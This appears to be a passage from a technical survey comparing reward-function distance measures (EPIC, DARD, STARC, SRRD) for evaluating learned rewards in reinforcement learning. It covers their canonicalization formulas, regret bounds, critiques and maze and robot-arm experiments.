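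Both versions are loose. Suppose the agent in the two-state case can choose its next state. A policy that stays in state 2 makes the transition 2 → 2 every time, while D gives that transition a probability of a quarter, so K = 4. With ‖R‖₂ = 0.71 and γ = 0.5, the theorem limits the regret to about 91 times the EPIC distance. Since the largest possible regret in this task is 2, the bound is informative only if the distance is below 0.022, which requires a correlation above 0.999. The version with σ requires a correlation above 0.97. Because K grows with the number of states, the theorem is mainly useful for showing that, with adequate coverage, the regret goes to zero as the distance does.

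### Why broad coverage is the fallback

K is at least 1, and it is close to 1 only if D resembles the behaviour of both policies. If each policy's behaviour stayed the same over time, an equal mixture of the two would give a K of at most 2. The best coverage distribution for this bound is therefore a mixture of rollouts from the expert and the optimized policy.

An evaluator seldom has that combination. Getting π̂ requires training a policy on the learned reward, which EPIC is meant to avoid, and anyone who has π̂ and the true reward can measure the regret directly. The deployment environment may also be unknown. For these reasons, Gleave and colleagues recommend "broad coverage over plausible transitions". Broad coverage makes D likely to include the transitions the two policies produce, and leaving out impossible or very unlikely transitions keeps K small.

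The four-outcome task from the previous section shows how much the EPIC distance depends on this choice. Because the task has only one step, canonicalization just subtracts a constant, so the distance depends on the correlation between the raw rewards.

| | As learned | X repaired | A repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance over the training data | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Distance over the four outcomes equally | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
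| Regret | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |

Over the training data, EPIC puts the two repairs in the right order, unlike mean error and ranking accuracy. Correlation depends on squared errors, so the error of 3 on X counts 36 times as much as the error of 0.5 on A. But the distances, 0.17 and 0.15, are still small enough to look reassuring, even though both rewards have the worst possible regret. When all four outcomes count equally, both distances are close to 0.9, which is clearly too large to pass.

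### Path and Cliff

Gleave and colleagues illustrate the case for a broad distribution with two hand-written rewards, Path and Cliff, for a 3 by 3 grid. If every move succeeds, both rewards have the same optimal policy, which walks along the middle row. Comparing policies trained on each would therefore suggest that the rewards are interchangeable.

The difference appears when the agent may slip. Cliff gives a penalty of 4 for falling off the edge. If the risk of slipping is high enough, the optimal policy for Cliff takes the top row and incurs a penalty of 1 to stay away from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85.

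Gleave and colleagues calculated the distance using a uniform distribution over states and actions, with every move succeeding, and needed no data from a slippery grid. This distribution includes deliberately stepping off the edge, which neither optimal policy would do. Rollouts of the expert and of the optimized policy lack this transition, so neither reveals the difference between the rewards.

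Whether 0.27 is a useful warning depends on how likely the agent is to slip. On a grid where it never slips, replacing one reward with the other causes no loss. EPIC still gives 0.27 there, because neither its formula nor the distributions chosen here change with the risk of slipping.

### Two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues compare EPIC with two baselines of their own. One of them, Episode Return Correlation (ERC), sums each reward function over whole episodes and takes the Pearson distance between the two sets of returns. Researchers were already plotting true returns against learned returns, and ERC summarizes such a scatter plot in one number.

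Shaping affects a return only through the first and last states, so it doesn't affect ERC if these are the same in every episode. If episodes start in different states, shaping can badly distort ERC. Suppose there are two starting states and shaping gives one of them a huge potential under both rewards. Every return from that state falls by the same huge amount under both rewards. This gap between the two starting states outweighs all other variation in the returns, so the distance approaches 0 however different the rewards are. If the potential has opposite signs in the two rewards, the distance approaches 1.

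Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) handles shaping by searching every rescaled and shaped version of the first reward for the one closest to the second, measured by the average difference over D. This difference depends on the second reward's scale, so NPEC divides it by the result of the same search starting from a reward of zero everywhere, which keeps the answer between 0 and 1. Searching over versions of both rewards wouldn't help, because scaling both towards zero makes the difference between any two rewards vanish.

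In large environments the search uses gradient descent, which may not find the closest version. The numerator and denominator can then both be too high, so their ratio can be too high or too low. NPEC can also change when the two rewards are swapped. One example has two states in which the agent always stays put, without discounting. One reward assigns 0 and 2 to these states, and the other assigns 1 to both. The distance is 0.5 in one order and 1 in the other.

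EPIC is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, which is useful when the true reward takes a lot of resources to query. A benchmark's builders can fit a proxy reward once and establish that it lies within ε of the true reward. Anyone can then add ε to a learned reward's distance from the proxy to get an upper bound on its distance from the true reward, provided all the distances use the same distributions.

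When there is no true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between rewards learned by different methods or from different data. They expect rewards in a large cluster to be more likely correct. Such agreement is weaker evidence than a comparison with the true reward, because methods that share a gap in their data may all make the same mistake there.

### Objections to EPIC

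Skalse and colleagues begin their critique by strengthening the guarantee. Gleave and colleagues' theorem compares the two optimal policies, but training often stops short of the optimum. Skalse and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for any change of policy that does not lower the learned return. The true return can then fall by at most a constant times ‖R‖₂ times the EPIC distance. If D_S and D_A give some weight to every state and action, the same constant works for all dynamics and all starting states.

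Skalse and colleagues object to measuring the loss against ‖R‖₂. What matters in practice is how large the loss is relative to the range between the worst policy's return and the best policy's return, and this range can be tiny even when ‖R‖₂ is large. They prove that every environment has pairs of rewards that are arbitrarily close by EPIC, even though optimizing one gives the worst possible result under the other.

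One can easily construct such a pair by scaling down a reward and its negative, then adding to each the same large reward for a jump that the environment doesn't allow. (If every transition is possible, the shared part can instead move reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.) If the shared part is 100 times as large as the opposed part in root-mean-square terms and uncorrelated with it, the EPIC distance is about 0.01. But the agent never makes the jump, so only the opposed part affects its behaviour, and the best policy for one reward is the worst for the other. Leaving the jump out of D doesn't help, because the averages in the canonicalization still include its reward, which adds a large shared potential to ordinary transitions.

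EPIC's purpose partly answers this objection. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that Gleave and colleagues designed it to be independent of the environment's dynamics. In an environment that allowed the jump, both rewards would lead the agent to pursue it, and the small distance would fairly describe how much they agree. This design is reasonable for an evaluator who doesn't know where the agent will work, but the objection still holds for one who knows that the jump will never be possible.

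The remaining objection is that EPIC can raise false alarms. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a large EPIC distance doesn't imply a large regret, and that no distance could imply this in every environment. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, and rewards depend only on states, all policies earn the same reward and the regret is always zero. But Skalse and colleagues found pairs of rewards with a positive EPIC distance that rank all policies identically in every possible environment.

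In their example, only one action in one state, here called pulling a lever in state 1, earns any reward. The first reward function gives 1 if the pull leads to state 1 and a small amount, say 0.1, if it leads to state 2. The second swaps these values. If a pull leads to state 1 with probability p, its average reward is p + 0.1(1 − p) under the first function and 0.1p + (1 − p) under the second. Both averages are positive for every p, so under either function the best policy maximizes the discounted number of pulls. Yet with two states, two actions, uniform distributions and γ = 0.5, the EPIC distance between the two functions is 0.74, slightly more than for unrelated rewards.

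In this example, the same actions are optimal under both rewards whatever the dynamics, so the possibility of changed dynamics does not justify the positive EPIC distance. Adding a second action in state 1 that gives 0.5 under both rewards can make the optimal actions differ. If the lever always leads to state 2, pulling it is worth 0.1 under the first reward and 1 under the second, so the second action is optimal under the first reward and pulling the lever is optimal under the second. Most tasks have more than one source of reward, and in those a positive EPIC distance will often mean that the two rewards have different optimal actions in some environment.

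## Theory of the later distances: DARD, STARC and SRRD

Most objections to EPIC arise because it does not depend on the environment, whereas the later distances partly do. DARD and STARC use the environment's transition probabilities, while SRRD relies on the transitions in a recorded sample.

### DARD: averages over nearby transitions

EPIC and DARD canonicalize a reward with formulas that look nearly the same:

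EPIC: C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)]

DARD: C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S″)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S′, A, S″)]

EPIC draws S and S′ independently from one fixed distribution over states. DARD, introduced by Wulfe and colleagues, instead uses a transition model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. S′ is a state the agent might reach by taking a random action in s, and S″ is a state it might reach by taking a random action in s′. The averages for leaving s and s′ therefore include only transitions that the environment allows. The random actions are drawn from all available actions because a policy in training may try any of them. DARD then computes the Pearson distance over a coverage distribution, as EPIC does.

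Suppose an agent on a line of 100 cells can stay put or move one cell at a time. Only about 3% of the pairs of cells that EPIC draws at random are possible moves. To canonicalize the move from cell 5 to cell 6, DARD draws S′ from the cells reachable from cell 5 (4, 5 and 6) and S″ from those reachable from cell 6 (5, 6 and 7). The averages for leaving cells 5 and 6 therefore use only possible moves. The term γE[R(S′, A, S″)] is still slightly off-distribution, because S″ is reachable from cell 6 but not always from S′. Six of its nine combinations of cells are possible moves, and the other three are jumps of two or three cells. A learned reward may be wrong about these jumps, but they are much closer to its training data than a jump of fifty cells.

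The term can't use real transitions because it has to cancel the potentials that shaping leaves in the other averages. Shaping with a potential Φ leaves γ²E[Φ(S″)] in the average for leaving s′ and −γE[Φ(S′)] in the average for leaving s. Subtracting γ times the reward for going from S′ to S″ removes both. The potentials would no longer cancel if a true successor of S′ replaced S″.

Wulfe and colleagues prove that DARD is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality and is unaffected by shaping. To use it, the evaluator needs a coverage distribution and either a simulator or a transition model fitted to data. Errors in a fitted model can make different rewards look equivalent. The environment must also behave much the same after deployment, which EPIC does not require.

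DARD has a weakness where neighbouring transitions earn almost the same reward. If a reward depends only on the state the agent reaches, the DARD formula reduces to the reward of s′ minus the average reward of the states the agent could have reached from s. Suppose the reward is minus the distance to a goal and the agent moves one centimetre per step. Canonicalization then leaves only differences of about a centimetre, which are smaller than an error of a few centimetres in the learned reward. EPIC subtracts an average over all states, so it keeps the difference between being near the goal and being far away. Wulfe and colleagues recommend DARD only for environments where, at least in some places, nearby transitions earn clearly different rewards.

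### Why DARD has no regret bound

EPIC's regret bound relies on canonicalization changing a reward only by shaping, which preserves the optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues point out that this fails for DARD. The term with S′ and S″ depends on s and s′ jointly, whereas shaping adds one term that depends on s and another that depends on s′. A reward and its DARD form may therefore rank policies differently, and a small distance between two DARD forms may give little information about the original rewards. Wulfe and colleagues gave no regret bound, but Skalse and colleagues don't present a pair of rewards with a small DARD distance and a large regret, so the missing bound doesn't prove that DARD fails.

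They do prove that DARD can give a positive distance between two rewards even when every policy has the same return under both. In their example, three states form a cycle, and the agent moves from each to the next whichever action it takes. Both rewards are zero on every possible transition, so every policy has zero return under both. The rewards differ only on impossible transitions, where one is 1 for the first action and the other is 1 for the second. With uniform distributions and γ = 0.9, the DARD distance between them is 0.998, almost the maximum.

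This example works only if the coverage distribution includes impossible transitions. If the evaluator takes the coverage distribution from rollouts, as Wulfe and colleagues do, both canonical rewards are zero everywhere and the correlation is undefined. Even then, on the line of 100 cells, the reward for jumping from cell 4 to cell 7 affects the canonical reward for the ordinary move from 5 to 6. Two rewards that agree on every possible move can therefore have a positive DARD distance.

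### STARC: differences that no policy can turn into return

A policy determines the agent's actions but not the states that follow, so within one environment its return depends only on the average reward of each action in each state. Suppose pressing a button turns on a red or a green light with equal probability. A reward of 4 for red and 0 for green gives every policy the same return as a reward of 2 for either colour. Skalse and colleagues call a change S′-redistribution if it alters the rewards for individual next states but keeps the average for every state and action. Changing the reward of an impossible transition counts too, because that transition has zero weight in the average. One example is the large reward for an impossible jump that made the EPIC distance between opposite rewards small.

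An earlier theorem by Skalse and Abate describes exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment. They do so if and only if they differ by shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. EPIC and DARD remove shaping and scale. STARC also removes S′-redistribution, in three steps:

1. Canonicalize both rewards, so that rewards differing only by shaping and S′-redistribution become identical.
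2. Divide each result by its size, measured with some norm, to remove scale. (A reward that has become zero everywhere stays zero.)
3. Measure how far apart the two results are.

STARC is thus a family of distances, since the evaluator can choose a method for each step. The most practical canonicalization is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). Fix any policy π, for example one that acts at random, and let V(s) be its average discounted return from state s under the reward R. Then

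c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where S′ is drawn from the environment's transition probabilities for s and a. The result says how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. Reinforcement learning researchers call this quantity the advantage of the action.

S′-redistribution does not change c(R), because the formula uses only averages over next states. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s) in every state, which cancels the change in R. On a 10 by 10 grid with four moves, a reward function has 40,000 entries, one for each conceivable transition. VAL leaves 400 distinct values, one for each state and move. Their average under π is zero in every state, so only 300 of them can vary freely. These 300 numbers contain everything in the reward that can affect the ranking of policies.

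The evaluator can measure size in the second step with the sum of absolute values, the root of the sum of squares, or the largest absolute value. Skalse and colleagues show that the gap between the returns of the best and worst policies also works. They also prove that, for a norm based on squares, each class of equivalent rewards has exactly one smallest member. Using that member as the canonical form gives tighter regret bounds than other choices.

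### One pair of rewards in different environments

In the lever example from the EPIC section, a pull earns 1 or 0.1 depending on the next state, and the second reward function swaps the two numbers. The EPIC distance between these equivalent functions is 0.74. Under VAL, their canonical rewards are positive multiples of each other, so every STARC distance between them is zero.

In the version with a second action in state 1 that earns 0.5 under both functions, suppose that both actions lead to state 1 with the same probability p. Pulling the lever then earns an average of 0.1 + 0.9p under the first function and 1 − 0.9p under the second. If p is 0.5, both averages are 0.55, so pulling is better under both functions and the STARC distance is zero. If p is 0.3, the averages are 0.37 and 0.73, so pulling is worse under the first function and better under the second. The STARC distance is then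 2, the maximum, if both later steps use the root of the sum of squares. The distance is zero when p is between 4/9 and 5/9, and 2 when p is below 4/9 or above 5/9.

EPIC gives a distance of 0.88 for this pair at γ = 0.5, whatever p is. STARC's distance is correct for each environment only if the evaluator uses the right value of p. An evaluator who estimates p as 0.5 when it is 0.4 gets a STARC distance of zero for two rewards that disagree completely.

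### What soundness and completeness mean

Skalse and colleagues compare the true return lost with the gap between the best and worst policy's true return, called the range here. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that

J_R(π₁) − J_R(π₂) ≤ U × range × d(R, R̂)

for all pairs of rewards and all pairs of policies in which π₂ has at least as high a learned return as π₁. A small distance then guarantees a small loss, even if training stops short of the optimum.

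A distance is complete if a large value always corresponds to some possible loss. Formally, there must be a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with J_R̂(π₂) ≥ J_R̂(π₁) satisfies

J_R(π₁) − J_R(π₂) ≥ L × range × d(R, R̂).

The definition also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if all policies earn the same under each of them. All STARC distances are sound and complete.

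The reason is geometric. A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it visits each transition, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is a linear function of this point, so each reward has a direction in which its return rises fastest. If the directions for R and R̂ are the same, the two rewards rank every pair of policies the same way. If there is an angle between them, a step at right angles to the direction for R̂ leaves the learned return unchanged but can change the true return. The largest such change grows with the angle. The set of points that policies can reach always contains a small ball, so some pair of policies differs by such a step. STARC distances measure this angle, up to constant factors.

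It follows that any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors. Let W be the largest possible loss as a share of the range. Completeness of the first distance and soundness of the second give

L₁ × d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂ × d₂,

so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂, and the same argument works the other way round. From this Skalse and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't expect to improve on STARC substantially.

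That conclusion is too strong for practical use, because the theorem doesn't give the size of the constants. Suppose two distances agree to within a factor of ten. Learned rewards P and Q may score 0.1 and 0.2 under the first distance but 0.5 and 0.2 under the second. An evaluator would then choose P using the first distance and Q using the second, even though the two distances are equivalent under the theorem.

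A further theorem shows that a distance built like EPIC is unsound, whichever norm it uses, if its canonicalization is linear and removes shaping but not S′-redistribution. Replacing EPIC's correlation with another measure of difference would therefore not make it sound. The canonicalization has to take the environment into account.

### The worst pair of policies

The guarantees are about the worst pair of policies, which may be unrelated to the policy that training produces. In the example from the first section, the user prefers A to B and B to C, while the learned reward swaps B and C. Suppose the true rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the learned rewards are 2, 0 and 1. Training to the optimum leads to A, so the regret is zero. But a policy that goes to A half the time and to B half the time has a learned return of 1, the same as a policy that always goes to C. Their true returns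 are 1.5 and 0, so choosing the second policy over the first loses three quarters of the range of true returns. The STARC distance between the two rewards is 1 on a scale from 0 to 2.

This is a useful warning if training may stop early, or if someone will use the learned reward to choose among a few existing policies. But it wrongly predicts regret after full training. Completeness guarantees a loss only for some pair of policies, and the optimized policy need not belong to such a pair.

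### Where the choice of data returns

With an unweighted norm, STARC counts every transition equally and is defined without a data distribution. In the four-outcome task, the distance therefore does not give the bad outcome X less weight for being rare in the training data. The distance is 1.85 for the reward as learned, 0.26 with X repaired and 1.75 with A repaired. The corresponding regrets were 2, 0.4 and 2.

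In small environments an evaluator can compute STARC exactly. Skalse and colleagues prove their theorems only for finite numbers of states and actions, but they describe how to estimate the distance in larger or continuous environments. The evaluator trains a neural network to predict V for a fixed policy, samples next states to estimate the averages, and samples transitions to estimate the norms. This requires only the ability to sample transitions, not a formula for their probabilities. If the learned reward will be used in a new environment, the evaluator can sample from that one. V may come from a separate environment designed to make V easy to compute, as long as the averages over next states come from the environment of interest.

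Sampling errors don't cancel when the norm adds up absolute or squared differences, so two equivalent rewards can have a nonzero estimated distance. Skalse and colleagues consider this acceptable for ranking rewards, though it makes a single distance hard to interpret.

The other difficulty is where to sample. Sampling uniformly is impractical if the states are camera images, since almost all random images are noise. Sampling from rollouts instead amounts to using a weighted norm, in which rare transitions count for little. The theorems still hold as long as every transition has some weight, but the constant U may have to be much larger. If the norm uses the training shares in the four-outcome task, and π picks outcomes at those shares too, the distance for the reward as learned drops from 1.85 to 0.35, but the regret doesn't change. U therefore has much the same role as the density ratio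 K in EPIC's bound.

### SRRD: when most rewards are missing

EPIC, DARD and STARC all assume that the evaluator can look up the reward of any transition. Nyanhongo and colleagues consider the case where the evaluator has only a sample of recorded transitions with their rewards. This case can arise even when the learned reward is a neural network, which gives a number for any input, because the true reward may exist only as annotations on recorded behaviour.

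EPIC's averages become unreliable in this case. The sample-based version averages the rewards for leaving a state by adding up the rewards in the sample and dividing by the number there would be if none were missing. Nyanhongo and colleagues show the effect in an environment with eight states and one action, where the reward is 1 for every transition, plus random shaping with potentials of up to 20, and γ is 0.5. The canonical reward for a given transition should be zero in every trial. Its standard deviation over 1,000 trials was 0 with all transitions present, 2.84 with about a third of them missing, and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

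In the extreme case, the averages for leaving s and s′ have no data, so EPIC's canonicalization only subtracts a constant and leaves all of the shaping in the reward.

SRRD takes its averages over transitions that the sample is likely to contain. It uses six sets of states:

| Set | States it contains |
|---|---|
| S₁ | states that follow s′ |
| S₂ | states that follow s, except those where the task ends |
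| S₃ | starting states of all recorded transitions |
| S₄ | states that follow those in S₃ |
| S₅ | states that follow those in S₁ |
| S₆ | states that follow those in S₂ |

Nyanhongo and colleagues begin with EPIC's formula and replace its random states with these sets:

R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S₁)] − E[R(s, A, S₂)] − γE[R(S₃, A, S₄)]

Every average now follows the direction of recorded transitions, but the shaping no longer cancels. What remains is

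γE[Φ(S₃)] − γE[Φ(S₂)] + γ²E[Φ(S₁)] − γ²E[Φ(S₄)],

which they call residual shaping. It would be zero if the states following s and s′ had the same average potential as the states in the whole sample. In most environments they don't. If an agent walks from left to right, the states that follow an early position are all on the left, while S₃ and S₄ cover the whole route. The residual therefore varies from one transition to the next and distorts the correlation.

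To cancel it, SRRD adds a reward for leaving each of the four sets:

+ γ²E[R(S₁, A, S₅)] − γE[R(S₂, A, S₆)] + γE[R(S₃, A, S₆)] − γ²E[R(S₄, A, S₅)]

Each added reward removes the potential of the set it starts from and introduces the potential of the set it leads to. The new potentials also cancel, because S₅ and S₆ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the sample contains every reward the formula needs, shaping has no effect on the result.

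The rewards for going from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅ are the most likely to be missing, because S₆ follows S₂ and S₅ follows S₁. But S₂ is part of S₃, and S₁ is part of S₄, so the sample contains at least some of these transitions. When the sample includes transitions between all pairs of states under every action, the SRRD, DARD and EPIC formulas give the same canonical reward.

### What the SRRD theorems show

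Nyanhongo and colleagues prove a theorem that ranks EPIC, DARD and SRRD by how much shaping may remain when transitions are missing. It applies to two equivalent rewards recorded on the same transitions, and assumes that rewards are missing only where the end state doesn't follow from the starting state. They divide the remaining shaping by an upper limit on the size of the canonical reward. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, this ratio is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD.

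The ranking is less informative than it looks because it depends only on the number of terms in each method's formula. The proof uses the same limit on residual shaping, 2M, for all three methods. It limits the canonical reward to Z times the number of terms, and in the worst case two terms remain for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD. SRRD therefore ranks best whether or not its extra terms make the canonical reward any larger. Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may not predict the order of performance in practice.

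Theory does give some reason to expect SRRD to do better, though. When all the hard-to-sample rewards are missing, the part of the residual that varies between transitions is at most (γ³ + γ²)M for SRRD, (γ² + γ)M for DARD and (1 + γ)M for EPIC. At γ = 0.5 these bounds are 0.375M, 0.75M and 1.5M. At γ = 0.99 they are 1.95M, 1.97M and 1.99M, so the advantage almost disappears. Another reason is that SRRD's residual consists of averages over S₅ and S₆, which often contain many states. Such averages tend to vary less than the potentials of the single states s and s′ that remain in EPIC's residual.

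The regret bound for SRRD has the same form as EPIC's:

J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂) ≤ 32K‖R‖₂/(1 − γ) × SRRD(R, R̂)

The constant is 32 instead of 16 because the canonical reward has eight terms instead of four. The proof assumes that S₃ (recorded states) and S₄ (recorded next states) have the same distribution, which is the kind of condition SRRD was meant to avoid. The step to ‖R‖₂ also has the gap described for EPIC. The bound doesn't cover the sparse, uneven samples for which an evaluator would choose SRRD.

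### The cost of looking ahead

Nyanhongo and colleagues object that STARC's value functions defeat the purpose of comparing rewards directly, which is to avoid training policies. Computing V requires evaluating a policy, an iterative process that can take about as much computing as some methods of learning one.

The objection is strongest for large environments, where each reward needs its own value network. But evaluating one fixed policy is usually easier than finding the best policy, because it requires no search for better behaviour. SRRD can also require a lot of computation. For a batch of N transitions and another of M state-action pairs, it takes on the order of N × M² reward evaluations. With 32,768 samples in each batch, that is about 35 trillion evaluations, compared with roughly a billion for EPIC, so evaluators have to use much smaller batches for SRRD.

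SRRD and STARC are also more closely related than the dispute suggests. Nyanhongo and colleagues describe a longer version of their formula, in which each added set of reward terms cancels the residual left by the previous set. Each addition multiplies the residual by another factor of γ, so it shrinks towards zero. If each new set of states follows from the last, the rewards added after s′ build up the discounted return from s′, and those added after s build up the return from s. These are the value functions STARC uses. SRRD stops after looking two steps ahead, which reduces computation but makes it depend on the cancellation of S₅ and S₆.

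### Matching the distance to the use

Each of these distances is based on a fixed assumption about how the learned reward will be used. EPIC allows for any change in the environment, while STARC covers every pair of policies in one environment. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, January 2025) instead defines separate distances for different uses of a reward. For the reward that swaps B and C, the distance should be zero if the reward will only be used to train a policy to optimality in the same environment, and positive if it will be used to rank existing policies.

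| Distance | What the evaluator supplies | What it ignores | What is proved about lost return | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Distributions over states, actions and transitions | Scale and shaping | Upper bound relative to the size of the reward | Uses rewards of impossible transitions |
| DARD | Coverage distribution, action distribution and transition model | Scale and shaping | No bound | Dynamics must stay similar, and nearby rewards must differ clearly |
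| STARC | Transition probabilities or samples from them, a norm, and a fixed policy for VAL | Scale, shaping and S′-redistribution | Upper and lower bounds relative to the range of returns, for the worst pair of policies | Finite environments only, with constants of unknown size |
| SRRD | Recorded transitions with their rewards | Scale, and shaping if no needed reward is missing | Upper bound relative to the size of the reward | Proof assumes that recorded states and next states are distributed alike |

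## Experiments in simulated tasks where the true reward is known

The guarantees for reward distances can't show whether a particular reward will fail, because their constants are too large or unknown. In a simulated task, experimenters can test this directly. They usually compute the distance over a chosen set of transitions, train a policy on the learned reward, and score that policy with the true reward. If the distance predicts well, rewards that are further from the true reward produce policies with lower returns.

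### EPIC in a maze

Gleave and colleagues ran experiments in PointMaze, a simulated task in which an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards from data generated using the true reward. One came from regression on labels for individual steps, and another from comparisons of five-step trajectories. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward from expert demonstrations while training a policy.

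They computed EPIC over rollouts from a random policy, an expert trained on the true reward, and a mixture that switches between the two with 5% probability at each step. The distances below are multiplied by 1,000, so 1,000 is the maximum and 707 means no correlation. Returns are averaged over nine training runs, and returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC, random rollouts | EPIC, expert rollouts | EPIC, mixture | Return | Return with the wall moved |
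|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

EPIC ranks the four learned rewards in the same order on all three sets of rollouts, and each distance changes by less than a factor of two. The two rewards with small distances produced good policies and the two with large distances produced bad ones, although the policies trained alongside those last two rewards did well. The choice of rollouts matters little here because the AIRL rewards are wrong almost everywhere, so their errors show up in all three sets.

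EPIC is less informative about the two good rewards. The preference reward's EPIC distance from the true reward is two to three times the regression reward's, but their returns in the original maze are too close to separate. With the wall moved, the preference reward produced better policies than the true reward did. Since policies are scored by the true reward, training on it must have stopped short of the optimum. The returns therefore partly measure how easy each reward is to learn from.

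Gleave and colleagues moved a wall in the maze to show that EPIC predicts performance in an environment the evaluator hasn't sampled. Policies from the original maze run into the new wall, so they trained new ones in the altered maze. The distances computed in the original maze separated good rewards from bad, but so did the returns in the original maze. No reward in the table passes in one maze and fails in the other, so the experiment doesn't show an advantage of EPIC over training a policy in the original environment.

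Gleave and colleagues also saved each reward at intervals while it was being learned and trained policies on the saved versions. EPIC over the mixture and the regret of these policies rose and fell together. Computing EPIC is also much faster than training policies. In a simpler task, where the agent moves along a line, a low-precision version made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, whereas training policies on the rewards would have taken about four hours.

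### Mirage, a reward built to mislead

The four learned rewards were easy cases because their errors were spread out. Gleave and colleagues therefore wrote a fifth reward, Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except in a small area around a "mirage" state on the far side of the wall, where the agent gets more reward than it would at the goal. Policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward.

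Gleave and colleagues computed EPIC for Mirage over the three sets of rollouts and over four deliberately odd distributions. The regression reward, whose policies had a return of −5.47, is a useful comparison.

| Coverage distribution | Mirage | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Random rollouts | 17.0 | 35.8 |
| Expert rollouts | 0.05 | 33.7 |
| Mixture of the two | 397 | 26.1 |
| States, actions and next states from random rollouts, drawn separately | 42.4 | 128 |
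| Independent random values for every part of a transition | 0.06 | 398 |
| Random rollouts confined to a small square away from the goal | 0.03 | 705 |
| Rollouts heading for the corner opposite the goal | 0.05 | 206 |

An evaluator who chose the reward with the smaller distance would pick Mirage on six of these seven distributions. On expert rollouts, Mirage's distance from the true reward is zero apart from sampling error, because the expert has no reason to go near the mirage.

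Random rollouts reach it occasionally, so the estimates vary widely. The 95% interval around the estimate of 17.0 runs from 3.5 to 35.2, while the intervals for the learned rewards on the same rollouts are within 1% of the mean. An evaluator could treat such a wide interval as a warning that a few rare transitions dominate the result, but would get no such warning from expert rollouts.

The mixture works because stretches of expert control take the agent round the wall and stretches of random control then take it away from the goal. But if Gleave and colleagues had put the mirage somewhere that neither policy helps the agent reach, the mixture would have missed this error too. The mixture also requires an expert, and theirs was trained on the true reward.

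A broad distribution isn't enough on its own. Drawing every part of a transition independently gives the broadest distribution in the table, but most of its samples are impossible jumps, and it misses the mirage almost completely. It also gives the sound regression reward a distance of 398, about the same as the mixture gives Mirage. On the small square, the regression reward's distance is 705, as large as an unrelated reward's. The true reward probably varies so little inside the square that small errors outweigh the variation.

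Changing the distance formula doesn't help either. Gleave and colleagues' two baseline distances also rate Mirage as close to the true reward on random and expert rollouts and far from it on the mixture. Retraining reveals Mirage's error without requiring a choice of coverage distribution, because training pushes the policy toward high reward, and Mirage gives high reward where it shouldn't.

### DARD and EPIC's false alarms

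Mirage is a bad reward that EPIC can fail to detect. Wulfe and colleagues looked for the opposite mistake, where EPIC assigns a large distance from the true reward to a learned reward that produces good policies. They expected this mistake because EPIC evaluates learned rewards on impossible transitions.

The experiments used two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent travels to a goal while avoiding balls that move at random. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. The learned rewards were fitted to a shaped copy of the true reward, so a distance has to remove the shaping to judge them well. One extra regression reward was trained on transitions with shuffled actions and next states, the kind EPIC queries. The distances below are for random rollouts and are again multiplied by 1,000. Higher returns are better.

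| Reward | EPIC, Balls | DARD, Balls | Return, Balls | EPIC, Reacher | DARD, Reacher | Return, Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Regression, shuffled data | 14 | 12 | 11.9 | 27 | 31 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 690 | 28 | 12.0 | 182 | 50 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 697 | 110 | 10.8 | 165 | 64 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the EPIC distance between the ordinary regression reward and the true reward was 690, which suggests that the two are almost unrelated. But policies trained on the regression reward did as well as those trained on the shaped copy of the true reward. Training the reward model on shuffled data reduced the distance to 14 and left the policies' return unchanged. The large distance therefore came from errors on transitions that no policy can produce.

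In Reacher, EPIC puts the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward, although policies trained on the preference reward earned 32.8 and those trained on the regression reward earned 82.3. Over five repetitions, the standard errors of the two distances were 3.9 and 10.8, so the gap of 17 could easily be chance. EPIC may not reliably reverse the order, but it fails to detect a very large difference in return. DARD puts the two rewards in the right order, with a gap of almost five standard errors. The pattern is the same on expert rollouts, where the distances for the regression and preference rewards are 175 and 170 under EPIC, and 184 and 251 under DARD.

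Wulfe and colleagues chose conditions that suit DARD. In Bouncing Balls, they gave the reward networks the squared distance between successive positions as an input, which makes the networks especially unreliable on impossible jumps. In Reacher, they added a bonus for reaching the goal and lengthened the time between states so that neighbouring transitions would earn clearly different rewards. The results show that EPIC can fail in this way, but they don't show how often it does.

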